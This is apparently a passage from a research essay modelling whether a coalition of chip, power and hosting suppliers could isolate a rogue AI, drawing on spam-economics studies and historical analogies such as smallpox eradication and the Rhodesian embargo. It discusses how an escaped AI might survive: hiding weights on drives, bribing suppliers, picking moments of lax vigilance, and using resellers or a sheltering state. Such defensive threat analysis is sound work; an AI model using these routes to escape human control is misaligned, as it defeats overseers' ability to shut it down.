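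All this gains time, which is useful only if people use it, for example to persuade some of the defectors, trace the remaining copies or repair the software that the AI has been breaking into. Barnett and colleagues warn that unmonitored chips become more dangerous if algorithms keep improving, because the same chips can then do more. A coalition that stopped an AI from getting 530,000 chips might find a few years later that 50,000 were enough. Barnett and colleagues therefore include limits on algorithmic research among the measures that a halt to dangerous AI might need.

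### When a small remnant is enough

None of these benefits matters if the AI can do decisive harm with what it already has. An AI would probably need a great many copies working for a long time to run a large part of a country's economy or defeat its security services. But some kinds of harm depend mainly on knowledge. If a single copy could explain to a terrorist group how to make a new biological weapon, a few hours on one server might be enough. The AI would then need no more resources to do that harm than to survive, so one small defector would make the coalition useless.

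Not every rogue AI would be this capable. Wijk thought that an AI might have the skills to survive but not to cause significant damage, which would probably require further abilities or many more resources. In that case, the coalition is still worth maintaining after the first supplier defects.

The other danger is that the AI spreads again from a few surviving copies. Segerie argued that even restarting every machine at every large cloud provider would not be enough, because an AI "only needs to persist in one place to spread again". He gave a 60 per cent chance of an irreversible process leading to a gradual loss of human control once an AI could hide, adapt and resist shutdown. Ngo replied that more copies would make the AI easier to detect and shut down, and that an AI spending millions of dollars on chips would in effect be a large criminal organisation, which police have many ways to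 find.

Segerie and Ngo can both be right, because survival and growth have different requirements. Segerie's argument shows that a remnant is very hard to eliminate, and Ngo's gives reasons to think it would struggle to grow. The coalition's usefulness depends on whether growth would be visible before it was dangerous, and whether someone would then act. Segerie doubted that people would react in time, partly because rules against rogue AI would also hinder useful systems.

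Greenblatt worried most about attempts to slow down AI development in general, because the leading companies would no longer be pulling ahead and a surviving rogue AI might overtake them. He guessed that powerful AI systems at large could make a serious slowdown 20 per cent less likely to work. Ngo thought that a world able to pause AI development could easily restrain rogue systems too, and Greenblatt put the chance that Ngo was right at about 60 per cent. MIRI's proposed limits partly support both views. States would have to monitor any single site big enough to train a leading model, but the owner of a single H200 server could run K2.6 without telling anyone.

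Cutting off every chip would not delete the AI either. The 4-bit version of K2.6 takes up 594 gigabytes, so it can be stored on an ordinary hard drive without special chips or electricity. A rogue AI of that size could remain on a few drives for years and start again when somebody connected one to a suitable server. Suppliers would therefore have to keep refusing, and keep losing income, long after the last known copy had stopped and the danger seemed to be over.

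## What changes when the AI needs chips, power and hosting at once?

A rogue AI needs several things at once, such as chips, power and hosting, and few firms sell them all. Karnofsky's objection overlooks this by treating suppliers as though any one of them could provide everything. An input layer is one kind of input together with every supplier able to provide it. Ten offers of hosting do not make up for a lack of power, so the AI needs a supplier in every layer, and the coalition can cut it off by closing any one of them.

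### Closing a single layer

As before, let s be the support a supplier offers, as a share of what the AI needs. Suppose the AI finds three suppliers in each layer.

| Layer | Offers | Best offer |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 1, 0.6, 0 | 1 |
| Power | 0.8, 0.2, 0 | 0.8 |
| Chips | 0.1, 0, 0 | 0.1 |

The AI can take the best offer in each layer, but its worst layer limits what it can do:

support = min over layers (max over suppliers s) = min (1, 0.8, 0.1) = 0.1

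Isolation is 1 minus support, which works out as

isolation = max over layers (min over suppliers (1 − s)) = 0.9

The coalition therefore faces a weakest-link problem within each layer and a best-shot problem between layers. It needs every chip supplier or every power supplier to refuse the AI, but not both. If the AI can combine suppliers, their offers add up within a layer. Power in this example would then rise from 0.8 to 1, but the chip shortage would still limit the AI to 0.1.

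Suppose there are 200 hosts, 50 power suppliers and three chipmakers. Each refuses independently with probability 0.99, and any one that defects can meet the AI's whole requirement for its layer. The chance that a layer closes, meaning that all n of its suppliers refuse, is then 0.99ⁿ.

| Layer | Suppliers | Chance that all refuse | Chance that the AI finds one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hosting | 200 | 0.13 | 0.87 |
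| Power | 50 | 0.61 | 0.39 |
| Chips | 3 | 0.97 | 0.03 |

The AI needs all three, so its overall chance of getting them is 0.87 × 0.39 × 0.03, or about 0.01. If each of the same 253 firms could have supplied everything, its chance would have been 0.92. The firms are equally reliable in both cases, so the whole difference comes from dividing the three needs among different firms.

### Whose refusal matters most

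One supplier's refusal makes a difference only if all the others in its layer refuse and the AI can get everything else it needs. For a chipmaker in this example, the chance of that is about one in three. For a host it is about one in 630, because some other host will probably defect and the AI will probably lack chips anyway. By the c/B rule, a chipmaker should refuse if it would lose less by refusing than a third of what isolating the AI is worth to it. A host should refuse only if it would lose less than 1/630 of what isolation is worth to it.

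Hosts therefore have a good reason to leave refusing the AI to the chipmakers. Hirshleifer expected free riding to be worst under the best-shot rule, which applies again here because blocking any one layer is enough to stop the AI. But free riding by hosts does little harm as long as the chip layer holds. If all 200 hosts sold to the AI, its overall chance of getting everything it needs would rise only from 0.010 to 0.012. If each chipmaker refused with probability 0.9 instead of 0.99, that chance would rise to 0.09. A coalition with limited money for compensation or enforcement should spend it on the chipmakers first.

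The danger is that everyone then relies on one layer, and the AI may find a way round it.

### When several layers fail together

Multiplying the three chances assumes that the AI's chance of finding a willing supplier in one layer doesn't depend on whether it finds one in the others. When suppliers within a layer tend to make the same decision, they are more likely to all refuse. The same tendency across layers helps the AI, because if one layer has a willing supplier, the others are more likely to have one too.

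Suppose again that p is 1 in half of all situations and 0.98 in the other half. The AI's chance of finding a host falls from 0.87 to 0.49, because every host refuses when p is 1. But its chance of finding a supplier in all three layers rises from 0.010 to 0.018. Hosts, power companies and chipmakers are careless in the same situations, so the AI's successes in different layers coincide.

An AI that could choose when to act would be much more likely to succeed. If p, the chance that a supplier refuses, were 0.9 in every layer when it acted, the AI would almost certainly find a host and a power supplier. It would have a 0.27 chance of finding a chipmaker, so its overall chance would also be about 0.27. Layers give the most protection when different people, using different information, decide whether to refuse in each one.

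### An AI that already has chips

In the example, the AI's chance is low mainly because it has to obtain chips, but an AI may already be running on working ones. It would then need only hosting and power, and its chance would rise from 0.01 to 0.34.

The AI could also get chips from someone other than a chipmaker. Manufacturers sell to server makers, cloud companies and distributors, any of which can resell the chips or rent them out. The smugglers who took more than 100,000 restricted chips into China in 2024 didn't need a manufacturer to knowingly break the rules. If the chip layer contained a hundred owners and resellers instead of three chipmakers, and each owner or reseller refused with probability 0.99, the AI's chance of getting chips would be 0.63 and its overall chance would be 0.22. Having few chipmakers therefore protects people only if somebody controls what happens to the chips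 after their first sale.

Hosting firms also tend to sell the layers as a bundle. A customer who rents an eight-chip server gets the chips, the building, the network connection and the electricity in one contract. A separate company generates the electricity, and it has already connected the building. A host can refuse by turning a customer away, but the power company will keep the AI running unless it finds out what one of its customers is doing and disconnects that customer.

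Suppose that 200 hosts own suitable chips and that each of 50 power companies serves four of them. A host can't easily switch to a power company in another region, so the AI needs a defecting host whose own power company keeps supplying it. If each power company would disconnect such a host with probability 0.99, the AI's chance is only about 0.02, far below the 0.34 it would have if it could pick its host and power company separately. If power companies never disconnect anyone, the chance rises to 0.87, the same as if there were no power layer. Colgan and colleagues doubt whether American officials could have the power cut quickly and lawfully, which suggests that the higher figure is closer to the present situation in the United States.

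A supplier that spans every layer is worse still for the coalition. Suppose that one state has its own data centres, power stations and chips, and refuses the AI with probability 0.95. The AI's chance in the original example becomes

0.05 + 0.95 × 0.01 ≈ 0.06

Five sixths of this figure comes from the one state. If there were three such states, deciding independently, the figure would be 0.15. Thickstun gives an example of this kind, in which a model reappears in Russia, where others cannot reach it.

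At a small enough scale, a company, and not just a state, can supply everything the AI needs. A company with an eight-chip server in its office provides the chips and the hosting, and its electricity bill doesn't look unusual to the power company. So an AI that needs only to keep one copy running is in the position Karnofsky describes, where a single defector is enough. Needing several inputs at once mainly hinders an AI that is trying to grow.

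### Stocks and flows

Refusals also differ in how soon they take effect. The AI uses electricity as it arrives, so if a power company cuts the supply, the machines stop as soon as any batteries and generators on the site run out. A host can act just as fast by switching off the server. Installed chips last for some time, so an AI can keep using the ones it has after a chipmaker refuses to sell it more.

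However, only a few firms can make new leading chips. According to *The Silicon Leash*, a blog post on why an advanced AI would need people, these chips require machines that print circuits with extreme ultraviolet light, and only the Dutch company ASML makes them. Each machine costs $180 million to $380 million and contains parts from a network of more than 5,000 suppliers. The post names Taiwan's TSMC and South Korea's Samsung as the manufacturers that use the machines for leading chips, but it leaves out Intel, which also has them. A new factory costs $20 billion to $40 billion and takes three to five years to build. The post's figures are second-hand. Chinese manufacturers have also made somewhat less advanced AI chips with older equipment.

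An AI would also struggle to become its own chipmaker. According to *The Silicon Leash*, TSMC and Samsung use the same equipment, but in one recent generation more than 80 per cent of TSMC's chips worked and fewer than half of Samsung's did. The post attributes the gap to knowledge that engineers built up over many years and never wrote down. TSMC gave the Americans it hired for its Arizona factory 12 to 18 months of training in Taiwan. The post concludes that even a superintelligent AI would depend on the human-run chip industry for at least 10 to 20 years. That is longer than Cotra expects AI systems to take to become self-sufficient, and much shorter than Lee's median estimate of 50 years.

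The longer an AI's existing chips last, the more slowly a refusal to sell it new ones would weaken it. AI Impacts estimated that a graphics processor lasts about five to seven years. If an AI had 530,000 chips of evenly spread ages, and each lasted six years, it would have half of them left after three years and none after six. But an AI that needed only eight chips at a time could keep the rest as spares. 80 chips could then last it 60 years, provided that the spares did not deteriorate in storage and it could replace the cheaper parts of the server.

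The AI would fall behind its competitors much sooner. If a leading company tripled its computing power every year, an AI that started level with it but could get no new chips would have at most a third of the company's computing power after one year and a ninth after two. Refusing new chips is therefore a good way to stop a rogue AI from keeping up with the leading systems, but it would do little to stop the AI from running on the chips it already has.

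This creates an awkward trade-off for the coalition, because the layers with the fewest suppliers are also the slowest to have an effect.

| What suppliers refuse | Who would have to refuse | When it takes effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hosting | Hundreds of firms or more | At once |
| Power to a known building | Usually one company, plus the owner of any generator | Within minutes or days |
| New leading chips | A few manufacturers and many resellers | Over several years |
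| Machines for making leading chips | ASML | Later still, since factories keep the machines they have |

Of all the suppliers, ASML comes closest to being able to cut off the supply of chips by itself. But chipmakers use its machines to make chips for everybody, so ASML could not cut off a rogue AI without also cutting off a chipmaker's other customers. Refusing to supply the machines would slow the whole industry and be of little use in an emergency, when people need to stop one particular system within hours.

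Cutting power to a known building looks much more promising, because the building has a single supplier and the effect is quick. But until someone finds the building, a power company could cut off the AI only by cutting off everyone who might be hosting it.

### Five things an advanced AI depends on

Chips, power and hosting are a simplified list. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) names five "survival dependencies" of an advanced AI: data centres, networks, autonomous robots, production, and power generation and distribution. He argues that such an AI needs all five to function at global scale, though some are enough on their own for it to survive locally or regionally.

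Here, the minimum is taken over five layers for a worldwide operation and over fewer for a hidden one. The claim about local survival is hard to accept literally, because a data centre without power is useless. It makes more sense for a site that already has machines and its own generator. Such a site does not immediately need factories or robots, which matter for repair and growth, and it may manage without a network for a while.

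Robots also differ from the other items on the list because an AI would need them only where it could not get human workers. Today's AI systems operate without robots of their own because people build and maintain the infrastructure they run on. Robots and willing people are therefore alternative sources of one layer, physical labour, and closing that layer means denying the AI both. This becomes harder as robots improve, even if no more people are willing to help.

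Gruetzemacher lists the five roughly in order of how much damage shutting them down would do, from least to most. Power comes last because a widespread cut could endanger hospitals, food and water for billions of people. He doesn't assume that anyone will be able to identify the AI's machines, and he thinks the authorities may well have to disrupt infrastructure indiscriminately. Then the cost of refusing, c, includes the harm to everyone who shares the supply. People may therefore be unwilling to shut down a layer even if it has few suppliers and cutting it off would work quickly.

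A rogue AI is easier to cut off soon after it escapes. Gruetzemacher describes a short period when a highly capable AI has not yet spread or built up reserves, so it still depends on computers and networks that people can identify. During this period it may have only one host and one power company. Later it could spread to consumer devices or other machines that the authorities cannot easily target, each of which would already have power.

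### Which layer proved scarcest for online crime

Computer scientists have looked for the scarcest of the several services that illegal businesses need at once, though nobody has yet had to do the same for a rogue AI. *Click Trajectories*, a 2011 study by Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues, traced the spam trade from the email to the delivery of the goods. The researchers collected nearly a billion web addresses from spam over three months in 2010, and recorded who had registered the domain names and who hosted the sites. They also placed more than 100 orders for drugs, replica luxury goods and software to find out which banks took the money.

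They judged a target by what the spammers would pay to replace the service and how much revenue the spammers would lose in the meantime. Hosting did badly on both, even though just 100 internet addresses hosted the sites behind more than 80 per cent of the spam. The spammers could move to thousands of hosting companies and millions of hacked computers, and a virtual server from a host that ignored complaints cost as little as $30 a month. Web names were also easy to replace, at under a dollar each in bulk.

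Banking was different, with only 13 banks appearing in the 76 purchases for which Levchenko and colleagues had payment records. Three of them handled payments for more than 95 per cent of the spam-advertised goods. A new account took days or weeks to arrange. The researchers kept placing orders for four months, and although many sellers changed banks in that time, only one bank was new to the list.

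This is good evidence that a business with plenty of hosts can still depend on very few suppliers of something else. But it also supports Karnofsky, because nearly all of the world's thousands of banks were unwilling to handle this trade, and the three that did were enough to keep it going. A high enough price could have attracted more banks, whereas chipmakers are scarce because few firms can do the work.

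Levchenko and colleagues proposed a way to stop payments to spammers without the three banks' cooperation. A card payment needs the customer's bank as well as the seller's, and most of the customers were in Western countries. If American banks refused to pay the few banks that served spammers, the sellers would get no money. Researchers could keep the list of banks current by making test purchases, probably faster than sellers could open new accounts. The proposal seeks unanimity among the customers' banks, which answer to a friendlier government, because it is hard to get among the sellers' banks. Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011) warned against expecting too much from closing the three banks, since spammers had recovered surprisingly well from earlier blows.

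Payment had become a less promising target by the time of a later study, *Platforms in Everything* (Noroozian, Koenders and colleagues, 2019). The study analysed seven years of records from MaxiDed, a hosting firm that openly allowed many kinds of abuse, after Dutch and Thai police shut it down in 2018. MaxiDed had accepted 23 methods of payment. When PayPal became difficult to use, the firm turned to other methods, and customers increasingly paid in Bitcoin. It added eight more cryptocurrencies around the end of 2017. The layer model assumes that the AI needs every layer, but MaxiDed shows how a business can gradually make one of them unnecessary. An AI with cryptocurrency would not need a bank if its host accepted the coins.

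MaxiDed's hosting was even harder to cut off. The firm had no network of its own. Independent merchants rented servers from 394 ordinary hosting companies and offered them through MaxiDed's website, where customers could see which kinds of abuse each server allowed. Fifteen of the 394 companies provided half of the abuse-friendly servers that MaxiDed sold. Noroozian and colleagues did not think pressure on those 15 would have worked, because the merchants had hundreds of alternatives. Customers bought only a fifth of the abuse-friendly packages on offer, so the firm had far more supply than it could use.

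Many of the hosting companies probably did not know whom they were serving. Public records showed that somebody else was using the address for only 24 per cent of a sample of servers from 22 reputable companies. Deceiving these suppliers cost the typical customer only 40 to 54 per cent more than renting a similar server on which MaxiDed did not allow abuse. When a hosting company discovered the abuse and cancelled a server, the customer rented another. People with the riskiest uses took leases of about a month so that they had less to lose. *Hiding in Plain Sight*, by the internet-mapping company Censys, describes operators who similarly hide behind resellers of mainstream providers and move whenever someone blocks them.

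Noroozian and colleagues saw more hope in MaxiDed's finances. The firm made at most $280,000 in seven years, before paying for staff and offices, so a small increase in its costs might have ruined it. This favours partial refusal, which raises costs even when it cannot close a layer. But MaxiDed's owners also ran a file-sharing site on servers they obtained through the firm, and that site made more than $4 million. This gave them a reason to keep the host running even if it barely made a profit, and a rogue AI that controlled a hosting firm would have the same reason.

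MaxiDed's kind of hosting would be less useful to an AI than it was to spammers. The median price of its abuse-friendly physical servers was $146 a month. At Segerie's example rent of $1 per chip per hour, an eight-chip server costs about $5,800 a month, or 40 times as much, and many of the 394 companies probably had no such servers to rent. An AI could use cheap servers to store its weights or disguise where its messages came from, but to run a large model it would still need one of the far fewer hosts with the right chips.

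## What happened to real efforts that needed everyone?

Nobody has yet tried to cut off a rogue AI, but governments have attempted other tasks that needed nearly everyone to take part. They eradicated smallpox and have almost eradicated polio. From 1965 to 1979 they also tried to stop trade with Rhodesia, a British colony in southern Africa whose white minority government had declared independence to avoid African majority rule.

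| Effort | Who had to take part | Who did not | What they controlled | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smallpox | Every country | Nobody, in the end | Nothing | Last natural case in 1977 |
| Polio | Every country | Parts of Afghanistan and Pakistan | All known cases of the wild virus | 48 known cases in 2026 by late October |
| Rhodesian embargo | Every trading partner | South Africa and Portugal openly, many others secretly | The main routes to the sea | The government held out for 14 years |

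### Smallpox

A virus dies out if each infected person passes it to fewer than one other on average, so a country doesn't have to vaccinate everybody. Suppose that each case would infect five people if nobody were immune. Once more than 80 per cent of people are immune, fewer than one of those five can catch the disease, and the outbreak shrinks. If p₁ is the share of people immune in the first country, p₂ the share in the second and so on, and p* is the critical share, eradication requires

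min (p₁, p₂, …, pₙ) ≥ p*

This is the weakest-link rule applied to countries, assuming people mix mostly within their own country. Each country can tolerate some people who refuse the vaccine, but if any country falls below p*, the virus will survive there and spread to others.

In *The Smallpox Eradication Game* (Barrett, 2007), the economist Scott Barrett asked why the world managed to eradicate smallpox. In theory, free riding should not have been a problem, because once every other country has eliminated the disease, the last one has a strong incentive to do the same, as in the supplier game when c is less than B. But some countries couldn't eliminate smallpox without help, however much they wanted to. That help should also have been easy to obtain in theory, since the benefits of eradication were worth more than 400 times the cost, but the money was hard to raise. According to Global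 Policy's *Smallpox and Global Governance*, Barrett attributes part of the difficulty to free riding among the donors. Free riding is easier with money than with vaccination, because one donor's dollar can replace another's, whereas no country can eliminate smallpox on another's territory without its cooperation.

However, the countries with smallpox paid for most of the campaign themselves, according to Donald Henderson, who led the World Health Organization's programme. *Remarkable solutions to impossible problems*, a study of what smallpox can teach malaria campaigns, quotes him saying this and adding that few of them had spent much more than they were already spending to control the disease. This is compatible with Barrett's account, because a small amount of outside money can be both decisive and hard to raise. It also suggests that a coalition of AI suppliers might achieve a lot by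 redirecting what its members already spend on customer checks.

Some governments had good reasons to care less than others about eradicating smallpox. In Ethiopia, according to *Towards the endgame and beyond*, famine was a much bigger problem than smallpox, which circulated there in a mild form. The last natural case occurred in neighbouring Somalia in 1977. Somalia had only about a thousandth of the world's population, but a failure there could have undone the work of every other country.

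The eradication of smallpox proves that universal participation is possible, but it is a poor guide to how often that happens. The New Republic's *Disease Eradication and the Role of International Organizations* reports Barrett's 2003 finding that most eradication efforts had failed and only smallpox eradication had succeeded. The world has since eradicated rinderpest, a cattle disease.

### Polio

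The campaign against polio was supposed to take 12 years, according to *Challenges to global measles eradication*. It began in 1988 and has now lasted 38 years. Cases of wild polio have fallen by 99.9 per cent since 1988, according to The Sentinel's *World Polio Day 2026* (2026), and two of the three wild strains have disappeared.

VOA's *WHO reports six more polio cases in Afghanistan* (2026) counted 48 cases of the third strain by late October, 42 in Afghanistan and six in Pakistan. UA.News' *Pakistan records seven wild poliovirus cases since start of 2026* (2026) puts Pakistan's total at seven. Afghanistan had 21 cases in all of 2025 and Pakistan had 31, so cases have risen in Afghanistan and fallen in Pakistan.

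In Afghanistan the obstacle is the government. The Taliban banned house-to-house polio vaccination in September 2024, and vaccinators now have to wait for families at mosques and other fixed sites. The country had recorded only two cases in 2022 and six in 2023. The timing suggests that the ban caused much of the later rise, although a former UNICEF official told VOA that malnutrition and poor public awareness had contributed.

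Pakistan's government supports the polio vaccination campaign but does not fully control its territory. Militants who falsely describe vaccination as a Western plot to sterilise Muslim children have killed more than 200 polio workers and police guards since the 1990s, according to The Independent's *Pakistan's polio cases fell by half in 2025 despite attacks on vaccination teams*. Officials said that one recent drive had reached more than 98 per cent of its target population, but coverage in some districts can still be below p*, which is enough for the virus to keep spreading. A coalition of governments would have the same difficulty if one member sincerely ordered its firms to refuse an AI but could not enforce the order in a region it did not control.

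Polio is also harder to detect than smallpox, because most infected people have no symptoms. Health officials therefore test sewage as well as patients. A hidden AI poses a similar problem, since people can't assume it is gone just because they no longer notice it.

Motivation fades as an effort nears its end. As a disease becomes rare, parents see little risk in skipping the vaccine. *Towards the endgame and beyond* points out that refusers also make up a growing share of those still unprotected, so their decisions matter more. Money becomes scarcer too. Polio's missed deadlines led to cost overruns, which made donors reluctant to commit to eradicating measles. Suppliers who had shut down all but a few copies of an AI might likewise see less reason to keep losing income, just when the only defectors left were those nobody had been able to persuade.

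### Rhodesia

Rhodesia looked vulnerable to trade sanctions. It had no coast, earned about 40 per cent of its national income from exports, and relied heavily on one crop, tobacco. The British prime minister, Harold Wilson, expected its government to fall in "weeks rather than months". The UN General Assembly condemned Rhodesia's declaration of independence by 107 votes to two, according to United Nations University's *Cases of Practice*. The Security Council made some sanctions compulsory in 1966 and banned nearly all trade with Rhodesia in 1968.

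The two votes against came from South Africa and Portugal, which still ruled Mozambique. Rhodesia's goods reached the sea through their territory. Mlambo (2005), in *Prelude to the 1979 Lancaster House Constitutional Conference on Rhodesia*, describes how little the oil embargo achieved as a result. The Royal Navy patrolled off the Mozambican port of Beira, so oil came through Lourenço Marques, a port further south that the navy did not watch. More arrived from South Africa by road and rail.

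A UN committee estimated that Rhodesia exported $640 million of goods in 1973. Other countries reported buying only $171 million of that. The remaining $469 million, or 73 per cent, apparently left through South Africa and Mozambique and reached world markets under a false origin.

Mlambo's *Honoured More in the Breach than in the Observance* documents violations of the sanctions on Rhodesia by firms in France, West Germany, Japan, the Netherlands and many other countries, often with their governments' knowledge. An airline registered in Gabon sold Rhodesian beef as Gabonese, although Gabon produced no beef. In 1972 Japan recorded 445,000 tonnes of chrome imports from South Africa, while South Africa recorded sending Japan only 253,000. The two countries that openly defied the sanctions made it much easier for everyone else to cheat, because a buyer of Rhodesian chrome could claim to have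 bought it from South Africa. In the same way, a single large cloud company that openly served a rogue AI could rent computers from smaller suppliers and pass them on to the AI, and those suppliers could say they were renting to a respectable customer.

The countries leading the embargo broke it as well. From 1968 Shell and BP stopped supplying Rhodesia directly. Instead, the French company Total supplied it on their behalf, and they repaid Total with the same amount of oil. A British minister accepted this arrangement, which let his government say that no British oil was reaching Rhodesia. By 1976 the two companies had supplied nearly a fifth of what Rhodesia needed. The United States openly resumed buying Rhodesian chrome in 1972, arguing that it would otherwise depend on the Soviet Union. The UN committee could name offenders but not punish them, and Britain and the United States blocked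 attempts to extend the sanctions to South Africa and Portugal.

Sanctions hurt Rhodesia at first. Exports fell 39 per cent in 1966, and tobacco production dropped from 110 million kilograms to 60 million by 1970. But farmers switched to other crops, and factories began to make goods the country used to import. According to Mlambo, the economy grew about 8 per cent a year between 1967 and 1974. The Cato Institute (1985), a think tank that favours free trade, cites a lower estimate of 6 per cent a year from 1965. It also cites a calculation that the embargo cost Rhodesia $130 million a year and its neighbours Zambia and Mozambique $100 million.

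The change came when Portugal's empire collapsed in 1974. Mozambique became independent the next year, and in March 1976 its new government closed the border and began to apply the sanctions strictly. This was so expensive for Mozambique that the UN Security Council asked UN agencies to help it, in *Security Council resolution 386 (1976)*. Such help is like paying supplier R to refuse, since Mozambique controlled one of the two main routes and could not easily afford to close it.

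By 1978 Rhodesia's output had fallen by more than 12 per cent in real terms and income per head by a fifth. It is hard to say how much of this the embargo caused. Oil prices had risen sharply, and machines were wearing out for lack of spare parts. Guerrillas fighting the government could also cross the long border with independent Mozambique. Spending on the defence ministry had risen sevenfold in six years, and by 1979 more than 90 per cent of the country was under martial law.

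South Africa continued to help Rhodesia after Mozambique closed its border, as the UN Security Council complained in *Security Council resolution 411 (1977)*. So losing one of its two large defectors weakened the Rhodesian government but did not isolate it. In Mlambo's 2005 account, South Africa finally tipped the balance by imposing its own sanctions to push Rhodesia into negotiating. The Rhodesian government agreed to talks in 1979 and gave up power. Mlambo concluded that sanctions had been a significant cause, though not the main one, but his later study describes them as largely a sham. The two judgements are easier to reconcile if one distinguishes the years when South Africa and Portugal kept the routes open from the years after they stopped.

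### Do more participants help?

Rhodesia was also fighting a war during the embargo, so the case can't show what sanctions achieve by themselves. In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues compared 174 cases from 1914 to 2000. They gave each case two scores from 1 to 4, one for how far the country imposing sanctions got what it wanted and one for how much the sanctions contributed. They counted a case as a success if the product of the two scores was 9 or more. They also scored how much other countries cooperated with the one imposing sanctions, from 1 (none) to 4 (significant), and recorded whether the target received outside help.

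| Aim of the sanctions | Cooperation in successes | Cooperation in failures | Successes where target had help | Failures where target had help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Modest policy change | 1.5 | 1.9 | 9% | 10% |
| Change of regime | 2.0 | 2.2 | 16% | 22% |
| Stopping a military adventure | 2.5 | 2.2 | 0% | 27% |
| Weakening a military power | 2.9 | 2.4 | 11% | 25% |
| Other major change | 2.5 | 1.8 | 10% | 35% |
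| All cases | 2.1 | 2.1 | 11% | 23% |

Cooperation made no difference on average, but when sanctions aimed to weaken a military power or force another major change, the successful ones had more cooperation than the failures. Outside help to the target seems to matter more. Hufbauer and colleagues have found that roughly a third of all sanctions succeed. At that rate, the last row implies that about 19 per cent succeed when the target has help and 37 per cent when it doesn't.

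Cause and effect may run the other way for part of that gap. Hufbauer and his co-authors note that sanctions which drag on are more likely to attract a "black knight", their term for a major power that assists the target. Cases with such a helper lasted more than 13 years on average, compared with under six for the rest. The political scientist Bryan Early separates states that trade with a target for profit from those that give it aid for political reasons. Rhodesia had both kinds. South Africa's government helped because it feared becoming the next target, while Japanese firms sold Rhodesia cars to fill a gap that British firms had left.

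Several earlier studies of Hufbauer's data found that sanctions succeeded more often when one country acted alone than when a coalition did. *Multilateral Versus Unilateral Sanctions Reconsidered* (Bapat and Morgan, 2009) repeated the comparison with a different dataset, Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions (TIES), which then covered 1971 to 2000, and found that coalitions succeeded more often.

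The way cases enter the data could explain some of the disagreement. Countries look for allies mainly when their aims are ambitious, so coalitions take on harder cases. Many targets also give in when they are only threatened with sanctions. If large coalitions make the most frightening threats, the targets that hold out until sanctions are imposed will be unusually stubborn. A dataset of mostly imposed sanctions will then make large coalitions look weaker than they are, though TIES also includes threats. The same selection problem would affect any record of efforts against rogue AI systems, because the widest coalitions would presumably form against the most dangerous ones.

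Bapat and Morgan also found support for an earlier explanation by Morgan and Anne Miers. Additional members add pressure when a coalition makes a single demand, but when it makes several, the members rank them differently, and the target can split the coalition by offering some members what they care about most. An international institution can prevent this by holding the members to a common position. Bapat, Heinrich and colleagues (2013), in *Determinants of Sanctions Effectiveness*, tested many possible causes of success in different combinations. Only a few were consistently linked to success, including the involvement of an institution and severe costs to the target. In Hufbauer's figures, however, institutions took part in 21 per cent of successes and 22 per cent of failures, although they appeared more often in successes than in failures when the aim was ambitious.

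The demand that suppliers stop serving an AI is very simple, which should favour a large coalition. It would get more complicated if the members also wanted something from the AI. For instance, governments might disagree about who should get a captured system's weights, and an AI that understood this could offer itself to one of them.

### Pressure and denial

Embargoes usually aim to change a government's mind by raising the cost of its policy, so they can work even if some goods still get through. Rhodesia paid middlemen extra for its oil and still had oil when it agreed to negotiate. But someone who wants to stop every copy of an AI gains nothing from making the last one expensive to run. Stopping every copy is more like eradication, where a single surviving source can restart the problem. Stopping an AI from growing is more like an embargo, since partial refusal may be enough.

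In Hufbauer's data, the category closest to denial is the attempt to weaken a military power, which includes the blockades of the world wars. In 78 per cent of the successes in that category, the countries imposing sanctions also used other measures, mostly military force or the threat of it, compared with 35 per cent of the failures. There were probably only nine successes, but they suggest that refusing to trade seldom achieves denial unless somebody is also prepared to use force, which for a rogue AI would mean seizing the machines.

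A virus is in some ways easier to stop than an AI. It cannot bribe a health minister, threaten a vaccinator or pay the Taliban for their ban. Smallpox patients either died or recovered within weeks, so the virus had to keep infecting new people to survive. A copy of an AI can stay on one server or hard drive for years, so it could survive while spreading far more slowly. However, suppliers get repeated chances to refuse a running copy.

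None of these efforts was quick. The final campaign against smallpox took about ten years. But a nearly universal coalition formed much faster in 1990 to impose the UN embargo on Iraq. Iraq had just invaded Kuwait and threatened the world's oil supply, so most governments saw their own interests at stake. Even so, it took a war to get Iraq out of Kuwait, and by 1999 the coalition had weakened badly. A coalition against an AI might form as fast after an obvious attack, but it might have to last much longer.

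An AI may also need far less than a state does. Renting an eight-chip server for a year costs about $70,000 at Segerie's price, roughly one nine-thousandth of the value of Rhodesia's exports in 1973, without adjusting for inflation. An embargo that let through a quarter of Rhodesia's trade would have severely hurt its government, but a quarter of the world's chips would be millions more than one copy of an AI needs. If the AI grew to a million copies of Wijk's imagined model, the yearly rent would be about what Rhodesia's 1973 exports would be worth today, between $4 billion and $5 billion. Rhodesia exported goods on that scale with the open help of two governments, and an AI that large would probably need similar help.

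## Can a coalition hold when some suppliers would rather sell?

Many firms broke the embargo on Rhodesia because the trade was profitable. A rogue AI that had earned or stolen money could tempt its suppliers in the same way. The coalition would then have to pay them enough to refuse, or make selling too risky.

### The price of loyalty

Suppose an AI offers to pay an amount b to the first supplier that agrees to host it. A coalition that wants to pay its members to refuse doesn't know which of them will be tempted, so it has to match the offer for all n members. If b is $10 million and there are 100 suppliers, the AI needs $10 million and the coalition needs $1 billion.

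The AI can also raise the coalition's costs just by offering more. If it doubled its offer to $20 million, the coalition would need another $1 billion, while the AI would owe nothing until a supplier accepted. The coalition might also have to keep paying for years, because a stored copy of the AI could start making offers again.

A group of rich governments that feared a catastrophe could afford $1 billion, so the difference in cost alone does not decide the matter. A supplier that fears the AI also needs to be paid less than the full b to refuse. In the earlier example of three suppliers, R needed only slightly more than 2, although it gave up 12 by refusing. But nobody else can see how much a supplier fears the AI, and one that would have refused without payment can still ask for $10 million.

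The coalition could promise to match only offers that suppliers receive and report. If the AI approached three firms, this would cost $30 million, and the coalition would learn where the AI was looking for a host. But the promise would also reward suppliers for inventing or soliciting offers, so the coalition would need a way to tell which offers were real.

The AI's advantage also shrinks if it needs several suppliers. Suppose the 100 suppliers are all the same size and the AI needs 20 of them, which costs it $200 million. The coalition can lose 19, so it has to pay the other 81 a total of $810 million. That is about four times what the AI pays, instead of 100 times. If the AI needs 51 suppliers, the coalition pays slightly less than the AI does.

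### Defending every front

Economists have studied the same imbalance in armed conflict. In *Weakest-Link Attacker-Defender Games With Multiple Attack Technologies*, Arce, Kovenock and Roberson (2012) recall that after the IRA failed to kill Margaret Thatcher with a bomb in Brighton, it told the British government that the government would have to be lucky every time, while the IRA had to be lucky only once.

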